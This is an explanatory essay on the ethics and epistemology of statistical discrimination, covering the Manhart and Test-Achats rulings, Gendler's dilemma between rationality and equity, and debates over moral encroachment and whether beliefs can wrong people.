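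Governments might do better, but Coate and Loury's results on affirmative action are mixed. If the law requires employers to promote the same share of each group, the stereotype may disappear. But employers may instead lower the standard for group B so far that its members expect promotion without training, so few of them train and the belief that few are qualified stays accurate. Requiring employers to treat workers with the same test result equally would equalise the incentives, but a regulator could enforce this only if it saw everything employers see.

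The model shows that a group statistic can partly result from people acting on it. It does not show how much of any real difference arises this way, and it leaves out forces that might break the pattern, such as competition between employers with different beliefs. Still, it weakens the defence that an employer is merely responding to the facts, since employers' combined responses helped produce those facts.

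### What could be wrong with using an accurate statistic

Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether, and why, it is wrong to act on an accurate group statistic. The earlier applicants from groups A and B make a good test case. Both score 110 on a test with a reliability of 0.5, the group means really are 100 and 90, and there is only one job. The employer estimates their quality at 105 and 100 and hires the applicant from group A. (Whether the employer's belief could itself wrong the other applicant, apart from the decision, is a separate question.)

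The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends statistically sound generalizations, even those with exceptions. Liu and Liang (2020) draw on his idea to argue that evidence about an individual can be as statistical as evidence about a group. Calling someone "sweetie" suggests that the two people are in a relationship only because people who talk like that usually are. Aigner and Cain had raised a similar question about test scores. Even an individual applicant's score of 110 is informative to an employer only because of how other people with that score have performed.

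So the employer in the test case would still have relied on statistics by looking only at the scores, and the estimates would have been worse. If the groups are of equal size, the best estimate for an applicant with a score of 110 and an unknown group is about 103, which is too low for an applicant from one group and too high for an applicant from the other. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all generalizing. It does not show that all accurate generalizations are equally acceptable, because an applicant can study for a test but usually cannot change groups.

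Many people would say that the employer failed to treat the applicant from group B as an individual. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, traces this complaint to cases such as a 1965 protest at Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter. Staff there refused to serve anyone who looked gay because management considered young gay customers troublemakers. In their leaflet, the protesters asked that people be judged by their behavior. Beeghly argues that the complaint would stand even if those customers had been rowdier on average. But judging people by their group is not always wrong. A lost five-year-old who asks a stranger in a shop uniform for help does nothing wrong, even though the child expects help only because the stranger appears to be an employee.

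Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, avoids this problem by allowing generalizations but requiring respect for the person's autonomy. A later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, specifies that treating someone as an individual means taking due account of what their self-defining choices convey. On this view, an employer who threw away every application from group B unread would clearly wrong the applicants. The employer in the test case did read the score, which partly reflects choices such as how hard to study, and gave it the weight its reliability justified. Eidelson's account therefore seems to permit the decision, unless the employer ignored other easily available evidence of the applicant's choices. Some readers will think this is too lenient toward the employer. Beeghly agrees that Eidelson's account avoids the absurd result about the child, but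 denies that it works as a general theory of wrongful stereotyping.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that it matters where a difference between groups came from. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, as when sexist managers underrate women in performance reviews, from injustice that the data record accurately. A life insurer uses accurate data when it charges a victim of domestic violence more because such women are more likely to die in the coming year. But the insurer also treats the abuse as a reason to impose a further burden on her. Hellman argues that compounding an earlier injustice in this way always counts against an action, although other reasons may outweigh it. The argument also covers an employer who rejects someone for lacking skills that an unjustly underfunded school never taught.

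In the test case, Hellman would want to know why group B's mean is 90. She would see a moral reason against using the group mean if unjustly poor schools lowered it, but not if the groups differ for some innocent reason. Her argument is harder to apply to an applicant from group B who went to an excellent school, and who loses the job because of an injustice that only others in the group suffered. Hellman's examples concern people who suffered the injustice themselves, so the argument would need to treat the whole group as the victim, or explain why harming someone who didn't suffer the injustice also compounds it.

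Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, is sceptical of the argument and contends that some of its appeal comes from a different duty, concerning proportionality. Lippert-Rasmussen's own theory is that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because of the harm it does. In the test case, one applicant would miss out on the job whatever the employer did, so a single decision does little extra harm unless the applicant from group B was already worse off. The verdict changes if every employer uses the same formula, because the applicant may then repeatedly lose to a rival with the same score and, as in Coate and Loury's model, others in the group may stop investing in skills. The theory explains well why a widespread practice can be worse than an isolated choice, and why a company that screens millions of applications with one language model should worry more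 than a shopkeeper. It is less able to explain what is wrong with discrimination that nobody notices, such as secret racial profiling by the police, which many people consider unjust even when its victims never find out.

### Two rulings against accurate statistics

Courts have sometimes forbidden the use of a group statistic without disputing it. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power calculated from mortality tables and its own experience that its female employees would live a few years longer on average than its male employees. The women's pensions would therefore cost more, so it required them to pay more into the pension fund. In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that women as a class live longer than men, but held that the higher contributions were illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate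 against any individual because of sex, and the many women who die younger than the average man had to pay for years of pension they would never receive.

Screening off could not have settled the dispute, because no employer can determine by testing how long a worker will live. Sex therefore remained informative whatever else the department knew.

The European case concerned insurance. A 2004 directive required equal treatment of men and women but let member states exempt insurers if sex was a determining factor in the risk and the assessment used "relevant and accurate" data, as quoted in JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011). A Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged the exemption. The European Court of Justice declared it invalid in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*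 (2011), usually known as Test-Achats. The European Women's Lobby (2011) reported that insurers would have to stop varying premiums and benefits by sex from 21 December 2012. The court's reasoning was narrow. It objected that the exemption had no time limit, so member states could have departed indefinitely from the directive's own aim of equal treatment.

None of the moral theories fits both rulings well. Hellman's principle gives no obvious reason to object to the Los Angeles scheme, because women's longer lives are not the result of injustice. An argument from harm must count the harm to men, who pay more once contributions are equal, and to any women who lost discounts because of the European ruling. Eidelson's account fits better, because lifespan depends partly on choices such as smoking, which a price based only on sex ignores. But it seems to allow insurers to use sex once they have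 taken those choices into account, and neither court made that exception. The American ruling comes closest to the simple idea, which Beeghly criticises, that nobody should pay more because of their group, although the court applied it only to sex and only because an employment statute required it.

Neither ruling required anyone to ignore the statistics. Suppose a woman's pension in Los Angeles cost 15% more than a man's. With 2,000 women and 10,000 men, the fund could cover its costs by charging everyone 2.5% more than the men's old rate. Its actuaries would still need to know how long women and men live to calculate that figure.

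## Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

The Los Angeles pension fund could charge men and women equally without forgetting that women live longer. Individuals may find this harder, because the statistics they remember also shape their first impressions of people. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, argues that people who reject racial inequality therefore pay an epistemic cost, meaning a loss in what they know or how well they think. The argument has five steps:

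1. People cannot think without sorting things, including other people, into categories and learning which traits go with which category.
2. In a society structured by race, some of the true regularities link race to jobs, income or arrests.
3. Once people have learned such a link, it comes to mind automatically, even if they reject it.
4. These automatic associations impair thinking or take effort to control.
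5. The alternative is not to learn the link, which means ignoring base rates, and that is a failure of reasoning.

Gendler concludes that living in such a society appears to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

Gendler borrows an example from a CIA handbook to show why ignoring base rates is a mistake. A pilot who identifies fighter planes correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian fighter. In that area, 85% of fighters are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Out of 100 planes, the pilot would recognise 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. Only 12 of the 29 planes identified as Cambodian, or 41%, would be Cambodian, yet most people think the pilot is probably right.

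### John Hope Franklin at the Cosmos Club

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin told her to ask one of the attendants, all of whom were in uniform. He had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few. Nearly all of the club's many attendants were Black men. Gendler points out that, whatever else the woman did wrong, she does not seem to have neglected the base rate. It may even have been rational to assume that a Black man in a suit was an attendant.

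Whether the woman's guess was statistically sound depends on how many attendants wore uniforms. Suppose that 98 of every 100 Black men in the building are attendants and the other two are members in suits. If 1% of attendants wear a suit instead of a uniform, there is about one attendant in a suit for every two members, so her guess is probably wrong. It is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 2% of attendants wear suits. If Franklin was right that all the attendants wore uniforms, then given his suit, his race was no evidence that he was an attendant, and her guess was a statistical mistake as well as an insult.

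### What the associations cost

Gendler describes three drawbacks. One is that people recognise faces of their own race better than other faces. A review of nearly 40 studies, with more than 5,000 participants, found that people correctly remembered more own-race faces and falsely remembered fewer. This may be because white viewers use some of their limited attention to note that a face is Black, which leaves less for the details that would identify the person.

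Stereotypes can also harm the people they describe, through an effect called stereotype threat. The psychologists Steele and Aronson gave Black and white students a difficult half-hour verbal test. After adjusting for earlier SAT scores, they found that Black students did worse than white students when the test was presented as a measure of intellectual ability, but equally well when it was presented as a laboratory exercise.

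Suppressing an association may also be tiring. In experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Richeson, white students talked to a Black or a white person and then had to name the colour a word was printed in while ignoring the word itself. They did worse on average after talking to a Black person, and those who most readily associated Black people with negative words did worst.

Some of these findings support the argument better than others. Face recognition also depends on practice, and forgetting a statistic about arrests would not improve it. Stereotype threat requires only that people know what others believe about their group, whether or not it is true. Ignoring base rates would therefore not necessarily remove either problem. Large replication studies since 2011 have also cast doubt on this kind of mental fatigue and produced mixed results for stereotype threat.

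### Forbidden base rates

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) studies people who refuse to use a statistic. It defines forbidden base rates as generalizations that a committed statistician would use without hesitation but that deeply offend a religious or political community.

Their participants read about Dave Johnson, an insurance executive who was deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fire or break-ins damaged 10% of houses each year in three of the towns and less than 1% in the other three. Some participants also read that 85% of people in the high-risk towns were Black and 85% in the low-risk towns were white. Participants who learned nothing about race tended to say that Johnson should charge more in the high-risk towns. Those who learned about race tended to insist on the same price everywhere, especially if they were liberals.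 Racial egalitarians were also the angriest at people who used such statistics, and egalitarians who had inadvertently used them tried to reaffirm that they were fair-minded.

Gendler describes this as a kind of epistemic self-censorship. Madva replies in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* that the participants may not have been mistaken about the facts. Nobody had asked them to maximise the company's profit, and they may have taken the mention of race as a sign that the task was to avoid injustice. The liberals were no more inclined than others to dispute the figures or to argue that equal prices would be more profitable. They objected to harming people who were already disadvantaged.

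Equal pricing does not require ignoring the risks, because Johnson, like the Los Angeles pension fund, would need the figures for both groups to calculate a uniform price. Madva suggests that a better test of self-censorship would be whether people who had accepted the goal of maximising profit still overlooked the risks once race came up.

People may also condemn others for a judgment they make themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Social Judgments Reveal a Tension Between Morals and Statistics* describes a study by Jack Cao, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Mahzarin Banaji. Participants considered a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, only one of whom was a doctor. If more men than women are doctors, and not everyone who performs surgery is a doctor, the man is more likely to be the doctor. Participants tended to guess the man, yet they considered it immoral and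 incompetent when someone else made the same guess.

### Knowing a stereotype without thinking of it

Madva mainly disputes the premise that a link comes to mind automatically once someone has learned it. Some evidence supports the premise. In one experiment, simply knowing the stereotype seemed to produce automatic racial bias. People's bias was related to what they thought most white Americans believed about race, but not to their own stated beliefs about it.

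Madva answers that such studies concern highly accessible knowledge, which comes to mind quickly and often because people have encountered it so many times. Other knowledge rarely comes to mind. For example, a visitor to Montreal who hears that the locals consider elderly people excellent drivers might favour older taxi drivers for fifteen minutes. After that, the visitor would still know what the locals believe but would rarely act on it. The distinction resembles the one between information that a probe can read from a language model and information that affects the model's answers.

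Accessibility can also change. In one experiment, participants saw a Black or white face and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters formed a word. Normally, they recognised words that fitted the stereotype of the group, such as "rhythmic" after a Black face, faster than unrelated words. The pattern reversed among participants who had first recalled times when they had been creative. In another experiment, participants played a game in which they had to shoot people holding guns but not people holding phones. Those who had rehearsed the plan "If I see a gun, then I will shoot!" showed less racial bias, probably because the plan directed their attention to the object, which was all that mattered in the game.

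If Madva is right, people can keep what they know about groups and recall it when it is relevant. He predicts that people trained in this way could still recognise common stereotypes on a list, but doubts that anyone has tested this. The experiments show that associations can weaken during a task, but they do not show that the change lasts for years. In Cao's *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, participants learned facts about individuals that contradicted a gender stereotype. Their stated beliefs followed the facts, but their automatic responses still followed the base rates. A partial remedy is still enough to weaken Gendler's conclusion, which requires the trade-off between fairness and accuracy to be unavoidable.

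### Accurate stereotypes and distorted evidence

In the final step of the argument, Gendler treats ignoring a base rate as a loss. In *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, Puddifoot (2017) accepts that it can be one, but argues that applying an accurate stereotype often does more damage because it distorts the evidence about the individual.

Stereotypes do some of their damage by distorting memory. In a 1981 experiment, participants all watched the same film of a woman talking to a man, in which she drank beer and wore glasses. Those who thought she was a waitress were more likely to remember the beer, and those who thought she was a librarian were more likely to remember the glasses. Participants who learned her job before the film remembered 7% more of her traits than those who learned it afterwards, which could count in favour of stereotypes. Puddifoot replies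 that a smaller but unbiased set of memories is often better. A hiring panel might remember a female scientist's maternity leave but forget her semester at a prestigious foreign institution, and so conclude that she was not committed to her career.

Stereotypes also affect how people interpret what they see. In a 1976 study, participants watched one person shove another. 75% called the shove violent when a Black person shoved a white person, compared with 17% when the races were reversed.

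Neither experiment shows that an accurate base rate made judgments worse overall. Using a base rate to interpret an ambiguous act can even be reasonable, since weak evidence should leave more room for prior expectations. But people make a mistake when they count the base rate twice, once in interpreting the evidence and again in reaching a conclusion.

In the previous section's example, the best estimate for a job applicant from group B who scored 110 was 100, given a group mean of 90 and a test reliability of 0.5. An employer who has already marked the applicant's answers down to 100 because of the group, and then applies the formula, will arrive at 95. An employer who does not know the applicant's group would estimate about 103, which is closer to the best estimate. Removing names and other signs of group membership from applications can therefore improve accuracy, even though it removes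 relevant information.

Puddifoot wants employers to keep inequality in mind. They could read anonymous applications first, and later take extra time to consider obstacles that some applicants had faced. Time seems to matter, since in one study hurried and distracted people rated the work of male police officers above that of female officers, but the difference faded when they could give the task their full attention.

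Another reply is that people's associations may not match the true base rates. Gendler noted that in the mid-1990s, the homicide arrest rate was more than ten times as high for Black people as for white people in 23 of the 80 largest American cities, and she attributed racial differences in crime to the country's history of injustice. Puddifoot, in *Stereotyping*, cites surveys in which people overestimated both the share of violent crime that Black people commit and the risk of crime in areas with many Black residents. In another survey, respondents closed their eyes and pictured a drug user, and 95% pictured a Black person, although Black and white Americans use drugs at about the same rate. Someone who stopped making that association would lose no accuracy. Even a correct ratio is weak evidence about an individual when the trait is as rare as a homicide arrest, just as few women are nurses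 although women are far more likely than men to be nurses.

### Accurate statistics in the wrong place

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, identifies a flaw that can remain even when someone's statistic is accurate. People who believe a statistic also make assumptions, usually unstated, about the circumstances in which it would hold. Munton calls these circumstances the statistic's modal profile, and they determine whether it is projectable, meaning that one can legitimately extend it to unobserved cases. Someone who has an accurate statistic but is wrong about its modal profile will keep making errors when reasoning from it.

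Suppose 33% of group B students and 12% of group A students at a university fail first-year chemistry. The difference comes entirely from whether their schools had a laboratory. In both groups, students from schools without one fail 40% of the time, and other students fail 5% of the time. Eighty percent of group B went to a school without a laboratory, but only 20% of group A did.

A lecturer who knows the two failure rates has accurate beliefs about these groups. But if the lecturer thinks of the rates as belonging to the groups themselves, they will make wrong predictions after moving to a city where only 20% of students in either group went to a school without a laboratory. The lecturer will expect a third of group B to fail there, when the true figure is 12%. The same mistake causes errors at the first university, where a student from group B whose school had a laboratory has a 5% risk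 of failing, not 33%.

Munton argues that this flaw also affects ethically harmless statistics, and that it explains much of the concern about demographic ones. The argument weakens the assumption that someone who has learned an accurate base rate will reason well with it, but it does not apply to people who know why a figure holds and use it only where it holds.

Accurate figures can mislead people even about the population they describe. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* reports four experiments with 9,002 people, who tended to underestimate members of a smaller group after learning the true composition of the top performers. If 80 men and 20 women perform equally well, about eight of the top ten will be men, and people can easily conclude that men are better if they forget that 80% of the candidates were men. In this case, fairness to women requires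 paying more attention to base rates.

### When the facts have settled the question

In other cases, accuracy and fairness both require ignoring the group. Before their surgery study, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji examined such cases in experiments with 5,138 people. They called it "base rate intrusion" when someone mistakenly uses a group difference that facts about the individual have made irrelevant.

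In their main scenario, a charity chooses guests for an event solely by profession, and is likely to invite doctors but unlikely to invite nurses. Since doctors are more often men, the charity will probably invite more men than women. But among people in the same profession, men and women are equally likely to be invited. Participants rated the chance of an invitation from 1 to 7. The table gives their average ratings in the first experiment and in a later one with a revised scenario.

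| Person | First experiment | Revised scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | 3.70 | 4.46 |
| Female nurse | 5.58 | 4.61 |
| Male doctor | 6.18 | 5.76 |
| Female doctor | 4.36 | 5.51 |

The first experiment had 399 participants, some of whom judged a parallel scenario about spoons instead. Gender shifted the ratings by almost two points for both professions, although it should have made no difference. Similar errors appeared in scenarios about race, nationality and age.

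Participants also thought the female nurse more likely to receive an invitation than the female doctor, even though the charity preferred doctors. Some may have answered a different question, such as how well the person's gender fitted the profession. The researchers repeated the experiment with a check that participants had understood the scenario, and the error remained.

They then ran an experiment with 411 people, using a scenario revised in three ways. It no longer stated that more men than women would receive invitations, it left out the link between gender and profession, and it described the people more distinctly to make clear what participants already knew about them. With all three changes, the gap between male and female nurses almost disappeared, and the gap between doctors fell to a quarter of a point. Making only one or two of the changes reduced the error without removing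 it. The size of the intrusion depends heavily on how people receive the information. The researchers argue that the original wording is closer to everyday life, where people often hear about group differences and know little about the individual.

People also make this error when judging objects. In the parallel scenario, a factory kept or discarded spoons based only on whether they were intact, but participants thought it was more likely to keep an intact metal spoon than an intact plastic one. The three changes did not remove this error.

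### Where the evidence is thin

The replies to Gendler are least effective when there is little information about the individual. Puddifoot accepts that if someone must guess whether a randomly chosen woman is a scientist, a stereotype that links science with men makes a correct guess more likely. Madva's advice to recall stereotypes when they are relevant does not remove the conflict, because the stereotype is relevant to this guess.

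Puddifoot considers these cases "few and far between". That is plausible for a hiring panel with detailed applications, but less so for an insurer or for someone writing about a nurse whose gender they don't know. A writer who always guesses "she" will be wrong far less often than one who uses "he" and "she" equally often. The writer can avoid guessing by using "they" or asking. Suspending judgment in this way may appeal to philosophers who accept moral encroachment, the thesis that moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs.

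However, some decisions cannot wait, such as an insurer's price or a court's verdict. Gendler cites work by Farmer and Terrell on a justice system that tries only to minimise crime. Under a wide range of assumptions, it would convict members of a smaller group with a higher crime rate on less evidence, and so convict more innocent people from that group. Farmer and Terrell estimated that eliminating racial inequality in wrongful convictions in the United States would lead to about 1,900 more murders a year. Their estimate depends on a model of how convictions affect crime, but the conflict it describes arises because trials are imperfect, and a court that could always tell the guilty from the innocent would not need either group's crime rate.

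## Whether an accurate belief can wrong the person it is about

Courts and insurers have to act on their beliefs, but people form many beliefs about each other that they never act on. Suppose Mary tells a new neighbour that she works at the local university. The neighbour has seen staff records showing that 80% of the women who work there are administrative assistants and the other 20% are faculty. The neighbour concludes that Mary is an administrative assistant, tells nobody, and never treats her any differently. The statistic is true, and the neighbour has no other evidence about her job. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could be wrong with this belief.

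Whether an accurate belief can wrong someone depends partly on the kind of belief. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, whereas an outright belief takes something to be true. Fritz and Jackson point out that someone may believe both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that it will rain tomorrow, yet be more confident about the sum. A neighbour who believes outright that Mary is an assistant no longer allows for the possibility that she is on the faculty, while one with a credence of 0.8 still gives that a one in five chance.

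### Wronging someone in thought

Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, argue that people can wrong each other by what they believe, not only by what they say or do. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) explains why this idea is puzzling. Moral considerations are not evidence that a belief is true or false, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for or against holding it. And if the evidence already settles what to believe, moral considerations seem to have no role.

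In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu discusses a waiter, Spencer, who believes that a Black diner will tip less than the white diners. Spencer cites research showing that Black diners tip less on average, and insists that he bears no one ill will. Basu assumes that Spencer's belief wrongs the diner and asks what the wrong consists of.

The wrong might lie only in what Spencer goes on to do, such as giving worse service. Basu's counterexample is Jake, a security guard who believes that a shopper called Jada has stolen the purse she is carrying. Jake does nothing about it because he hates his employer. Basu thinks that he has still wronged Jada, even if she never finds out, just as an unfaithful partner wrongs someone who never learns of the affair. The wrong might instead lie in the mental habits that produce such beliefs. Basu replies that people have even less control over those habits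 than over their beliefs, so anyone who thinks that beliefs cannot wrong people because nobody chooses them should say the same about the habits.

In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu suggests that the wrong might be treating a person as an object to predict. The philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished between engaging with people as participants in a relationship and observing them from outside, as a scientist observes planets. Sherlock Holmes observes people from outside. In one film he infers from a callus that Watson writes a lot, and from a stain and Watson's figure that he likes custard tarts. Holmes is right, but Watson finds him rude. Basu thinks that people resent being treated this way, and that members of marginalised groups have a stronger claim against it because their self-respect depends more on how others see them.

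Mary could make this complaint whether the neighbour has an outright belief or only a credence of 0.8, since both come from treating her as a random draw from the university's female staff. Basu's account is therefore hard to reconcile with using base rates to judge individuals at all, although Basu allows that predicting people's behaviour is sometimes a way of caring for them.

The examples do not establish that a well-supported, unspoken belief can wrong someone. Basu does not say what evidence Jake has, so readers may object to his belief because they imagine he has too little. The example of the unfaithful partner shows that people can be wronged without knowing it, but they are wronged by an action. Holmes tells Watson his conclusions, so his beliefs are not unspoken. Spencer's case is the closest to Mary's, and there Basu assumes that someone is wronged without arguing for it.

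*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues that beliefs only appear to wrong people in such cases. A variation on the Cosmos Club story in *Morality Does Not Encroach* (Goodsell and Hawthorne 2024) supports this view. Sally, a union organiser, visits a club where nearly everyone of her own ethnicity is on the staff. She sees Jim, who shares her ethnicity, assumes he is an employee, and introduces herself, hoping to recruit him. Jim is actually a member of the club and an eminent scholar. Sally's belief rests on the same kind of statistic as the belief of the woman who ordered John Hope Franklin to fetch her coat, but it is far from clear that Sally has wronged Jim. This suggests that most of what was wrong at the Cosmos Club was the demand, or the attitude behind it.

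### Stakes and the threshold for belief

In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2020) distinguishes the claim that beliefs can wrong people from moral encroachment, the thesis that moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs. Moral encroachment offers a way out of the puzzle about moral reasons, because evidence can determine how probable something is without determining how probable it must be for someone to believe it. Suppose a harmless belief requires a probability of 75%, but the risk of an insult raises the requirement to 95%. The neighbour may then be 80% confident that Mary is an assistant, but should not believe it outright.

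In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger (2018) develops a different version, about what people accept, or take for granted in later reasoning. Everyone has to accept some things that are not certain, such as that the supermarket has not burned down. But a neighbour who accepts that Mary is an assistant treats the question as settled, pays less attention to contrary evidence, and is ready to act on the conclusion. Bolinger argues that a high probability justifies accepting a claim only if the best action would be the same if the claim were certain.

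Suppose the neighbour is deciding how to start a conversation with Mary. Asking what she does is worth 9 points whatever she answers. Talking to her as an assistant is worth 10 points if she is one and −20 if she is not. With a credence of 0.8 that she is an assistant, talking to her as one is worth 4 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20), so it is better to ask. Certainty would make it better not to ask, so the neighbour should not treat Mary's job as settled. If a mistake were still worth 8 points, the average would be 9.6, and the neighbour could take it for granted that Mary is an assistant.

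A single mistake about Mary may do little harm. But when many people use gender or race as a shortcut for guessing who has a low-status job, they repeatedly misjudge the same people and deprive them of chances to show authority. Bolinger considers each mistake worse because it contributes to this pattern, even when the person making it is a woman.

Bolinger also thinks that some evidence is stronger than its probability suggests. If an unidentified bus injures someone in a town where the Blue Bus Company owns 90% of the buses, it seems wrong to hold the company liable on that basis alone. Yet if two companies each owned half the buses, the word of an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time would seem to be enough, although the probability is lower. This may be because a witness's mistake would need some explanation, such as poor light, whereas nothing unusual has to happen for the bus to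 be one of the other 10%. Similarly, nothing unusual has to happen for Mary to be one of the 20% of women who are on the faculty. The neighbour would have a better reason to assume what her job is if a fairly reliable acquaintance had mentioned it, even if the probability were still 80%.

Bolinger argues that a neighbour who accepts the conclusion about Mary without adequate justification wrongs her even if they never act on it, because accepting it exposes her to a risk of mistreatment. But Bolinger says that someone reading old court cases for relaxation may conclude that the Blue Bus Company was responsible, since nothing will depend on it. The same would apply to a neighbour who somehow knew that they would never have to make a decision about Mary. Real neighbours can't know this, so on Bolinger's account they should usually leave the question open.

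Sarah Moss proposes a stricter "rule of consideration", which is to keep in mind that any individual may be an exception to an accurate generalization. Babic and Johnson King (2023) explain in *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty* that to know something, a person has to rule out the alternatives they should be considering. A staff statistic cannot rule out that Mary is an exception, so the neighbour does not know that she is an assistant. Moss's rule also applies to opinions about what is likely, so the neighbour does not even know that Mary is *probably* an assistant. Bolinger, by contrast, does not object to a credence of 0.8.

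### Moral costs and credences

Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, argue that moral stakes can affect the credence itself. Suppose the neighbour has not seen the staff records and has only read about a survey of 500 women at similar universities, of whom 400 were assistants. The neighbour's credence about Mary should depend on both the survey and their prior, the credences they had before reading it. One can picture a prior as a number of imaginary earlier encounters, and add the women in the survey to them.

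Someone who considers both possible mistakes about Mary equally bad might start with one imaginary assistant and one imaginary faculty member. After the survey, the total is 401 assistants out of 502 women, which gives a credence of 80% that Mary is an assistant. Someone who thinks it is worse to underestimate a faculty member might start with 100 imaginary assistants and 300 imaginary faculty members. The total is then 500 assistants out of 900 women, which gives a credence of 56%. In Babic and Johnson King's original example, the survey finds 70% assistants, and the second prior gives exactly 50%.

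Both people follow the rules of probability. Babic and Johnson King argue that no prior is neutral, because choosing one involves a judgment about how bad each mistake would be. A weather forecaster may reasonably worry more about missing a tornado than about raising a false alarm, and they argue that nobody has to treat the two mistakes about Mary as equally bad either. They consider a person who insists on treating them as equally bad rational, but "a jerk".

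However, the second prior reflects a strong factual conviction as well as a moral preference. Someone who starts with 400 imaginary encounters is almost certain, before seeing any data, that between 70% and 80% of women who work at universities are on the faculty. A prior with the same leaning but only four imaginary encounters, one with an assistant and three with faculty members, would leave the credence at 80% after the survey. The moral concern makes a noticeable difference only when combined with a strong factual conviction, and the badness of insulting Mary is not evidence for that conviction. Babic and Johnson King accept that enough evidence should eventually overcome any reasonable prior. After a survey of 50,000 women with the same result, even the person with 400 imaginary encounters would have a credence of almost 80%.

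They also agree that the credence should match the statistic (0.8 in the original example) when the figures cover a whole group that includes Mary and nothing distinguishes her from the others. They think such cases are extremely rare, because meeting people almost always reveals something else about them.

Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that moral encroachment should not affect credences even slightly, and that this is a serious problem for its defenders. Much prejudice consists of suspicions and doubts. A person who crosses the street to avoid a stranger usually thinks that an attack is possible, not that it will happen. A theory that applied only to outright beliefs would not cover such attitudes, so Goodsell and Hawthorne think that moral encroachment has to apply to credences if it applies to anything.

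But if anyone knows that 80 of 100 women are assistants, their credences that each woman is an assistant must average 80%. A neighbour who generously lowers the figure for Mary to 60% has to raise the average for the other 99 to 80.2%. Being more charitable to Mary than the evidence warrants therefore means being less charitable to other women, which Goodsell and Hawthorne consider unfair as well as irrational. They reply to the point about rare cases that it makes no difference whether the credences start out equal, because they object to favouring one woman without evidence.

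They extend the argument to samples. A visitor to a company with 1,000 female employees picks 300 of their names from a list, apparently at random, and learns that none of these women is in management. If 10 of the 1,000 women were managers, this would happen about 3% of the time. If 100 were, it would happen less than once in a million billion times. To keep expecting many female managers, the visitor would have to believe that something had steered the selection away from them. The visitor would also be too charitable to the company, because the sample is strong evidence that it discriminates against women.

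This is a good objection to moral priors strong enough to resist a lot of evidence. Babic and Johnson King can reply that they never defended every prior, and that the visitor's prior would be unreasonable. But that reply limits their proposal to cases where there is little evidence. Bolinger's version avoids the problem because it doesn't require changing credences, and it can still explain why a suspicion should not lead to rudeness. The neighbour with a credence of 0.8 does best by asking Mary about her job.

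### An explanation without moral stakes

The philosopher Georgi Gardiner defends evidentialism, the view that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. According to Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), Gardiner argues that racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence does not support them or they involve mistakes in statistical reasoning, not because they are immoral.

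Some of the examples in this debate are easier to explain this way than they seem. In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, a diner knows that 90% of the valets at a restaurant are Black. The diner might think it very likely that a Black man standing outside is a valet. But if nine of the ten valets are Black and 18 Black male customers are also waiting outside, only one in three of the Black men there is a valet. The diner has confused the share of valets who are Black with the share of Black men who are valets. Spencer makes a different mistake if he forms a firm belief about one diner from a difference in average tips, since many Black diners may tip more than many white ones.

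Mary's neighbour has the right percentage, but the evidence supports only the belief that Mary is probably an assistant. Babic and Johnson King describe Gardiner as criticising people for forming unqualified beliefs when their evidence justifies only qualified ones. Gardiner can therefore agree with Bolinger, without appealing to the harm a mistake would do, that the neighbour may have a credence of 0.8 but should not consider the matter settled.

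Basu grants that most people who talk like Spencer have false beliefs or bear some ill will, but wants an explanation that also covers someone with neither fault. Bolinger's reply is stronger because it compares cases with the same evidence. It seems fine for a bored reader to conclude that the Blue Bus Company caused an accident, but wrong for a judge to do so on the same figures. An evidentialist must either say that the reader is also making a mistake or explain the difference by what the judge goes on to do. Neither answer is absurd. People who think nobody should be sure that a lottery ticket has lost before the draw will probably find the first answer natural.

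### Whether a justified belief can still be wrong

Several defenders of moral encroachment hold that a belief that wrongs someone is never rational. This would remove the conflict between fairness and accuracy that Gendler described. Schroeder, one of these defenders, holds that the beliefs that wrong a person are those that falsely make the person's own contribution seem smaller than it was. On this theory, the neighbour could wrong Mary only by being mistaken.

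Goodsell and Hawthorne object that even careful people sometimes form such beliefs. They imagine a historian who concludes from ancient manuscripts that King Cheng of Zhou succeeded his father without difficulty. Cheng actually had to fight for the throne, but conspirators falsified the records. The belief unfairly diminishes Cheng, but it would be strange to call the historian unjustified for trusting the manuscripts.

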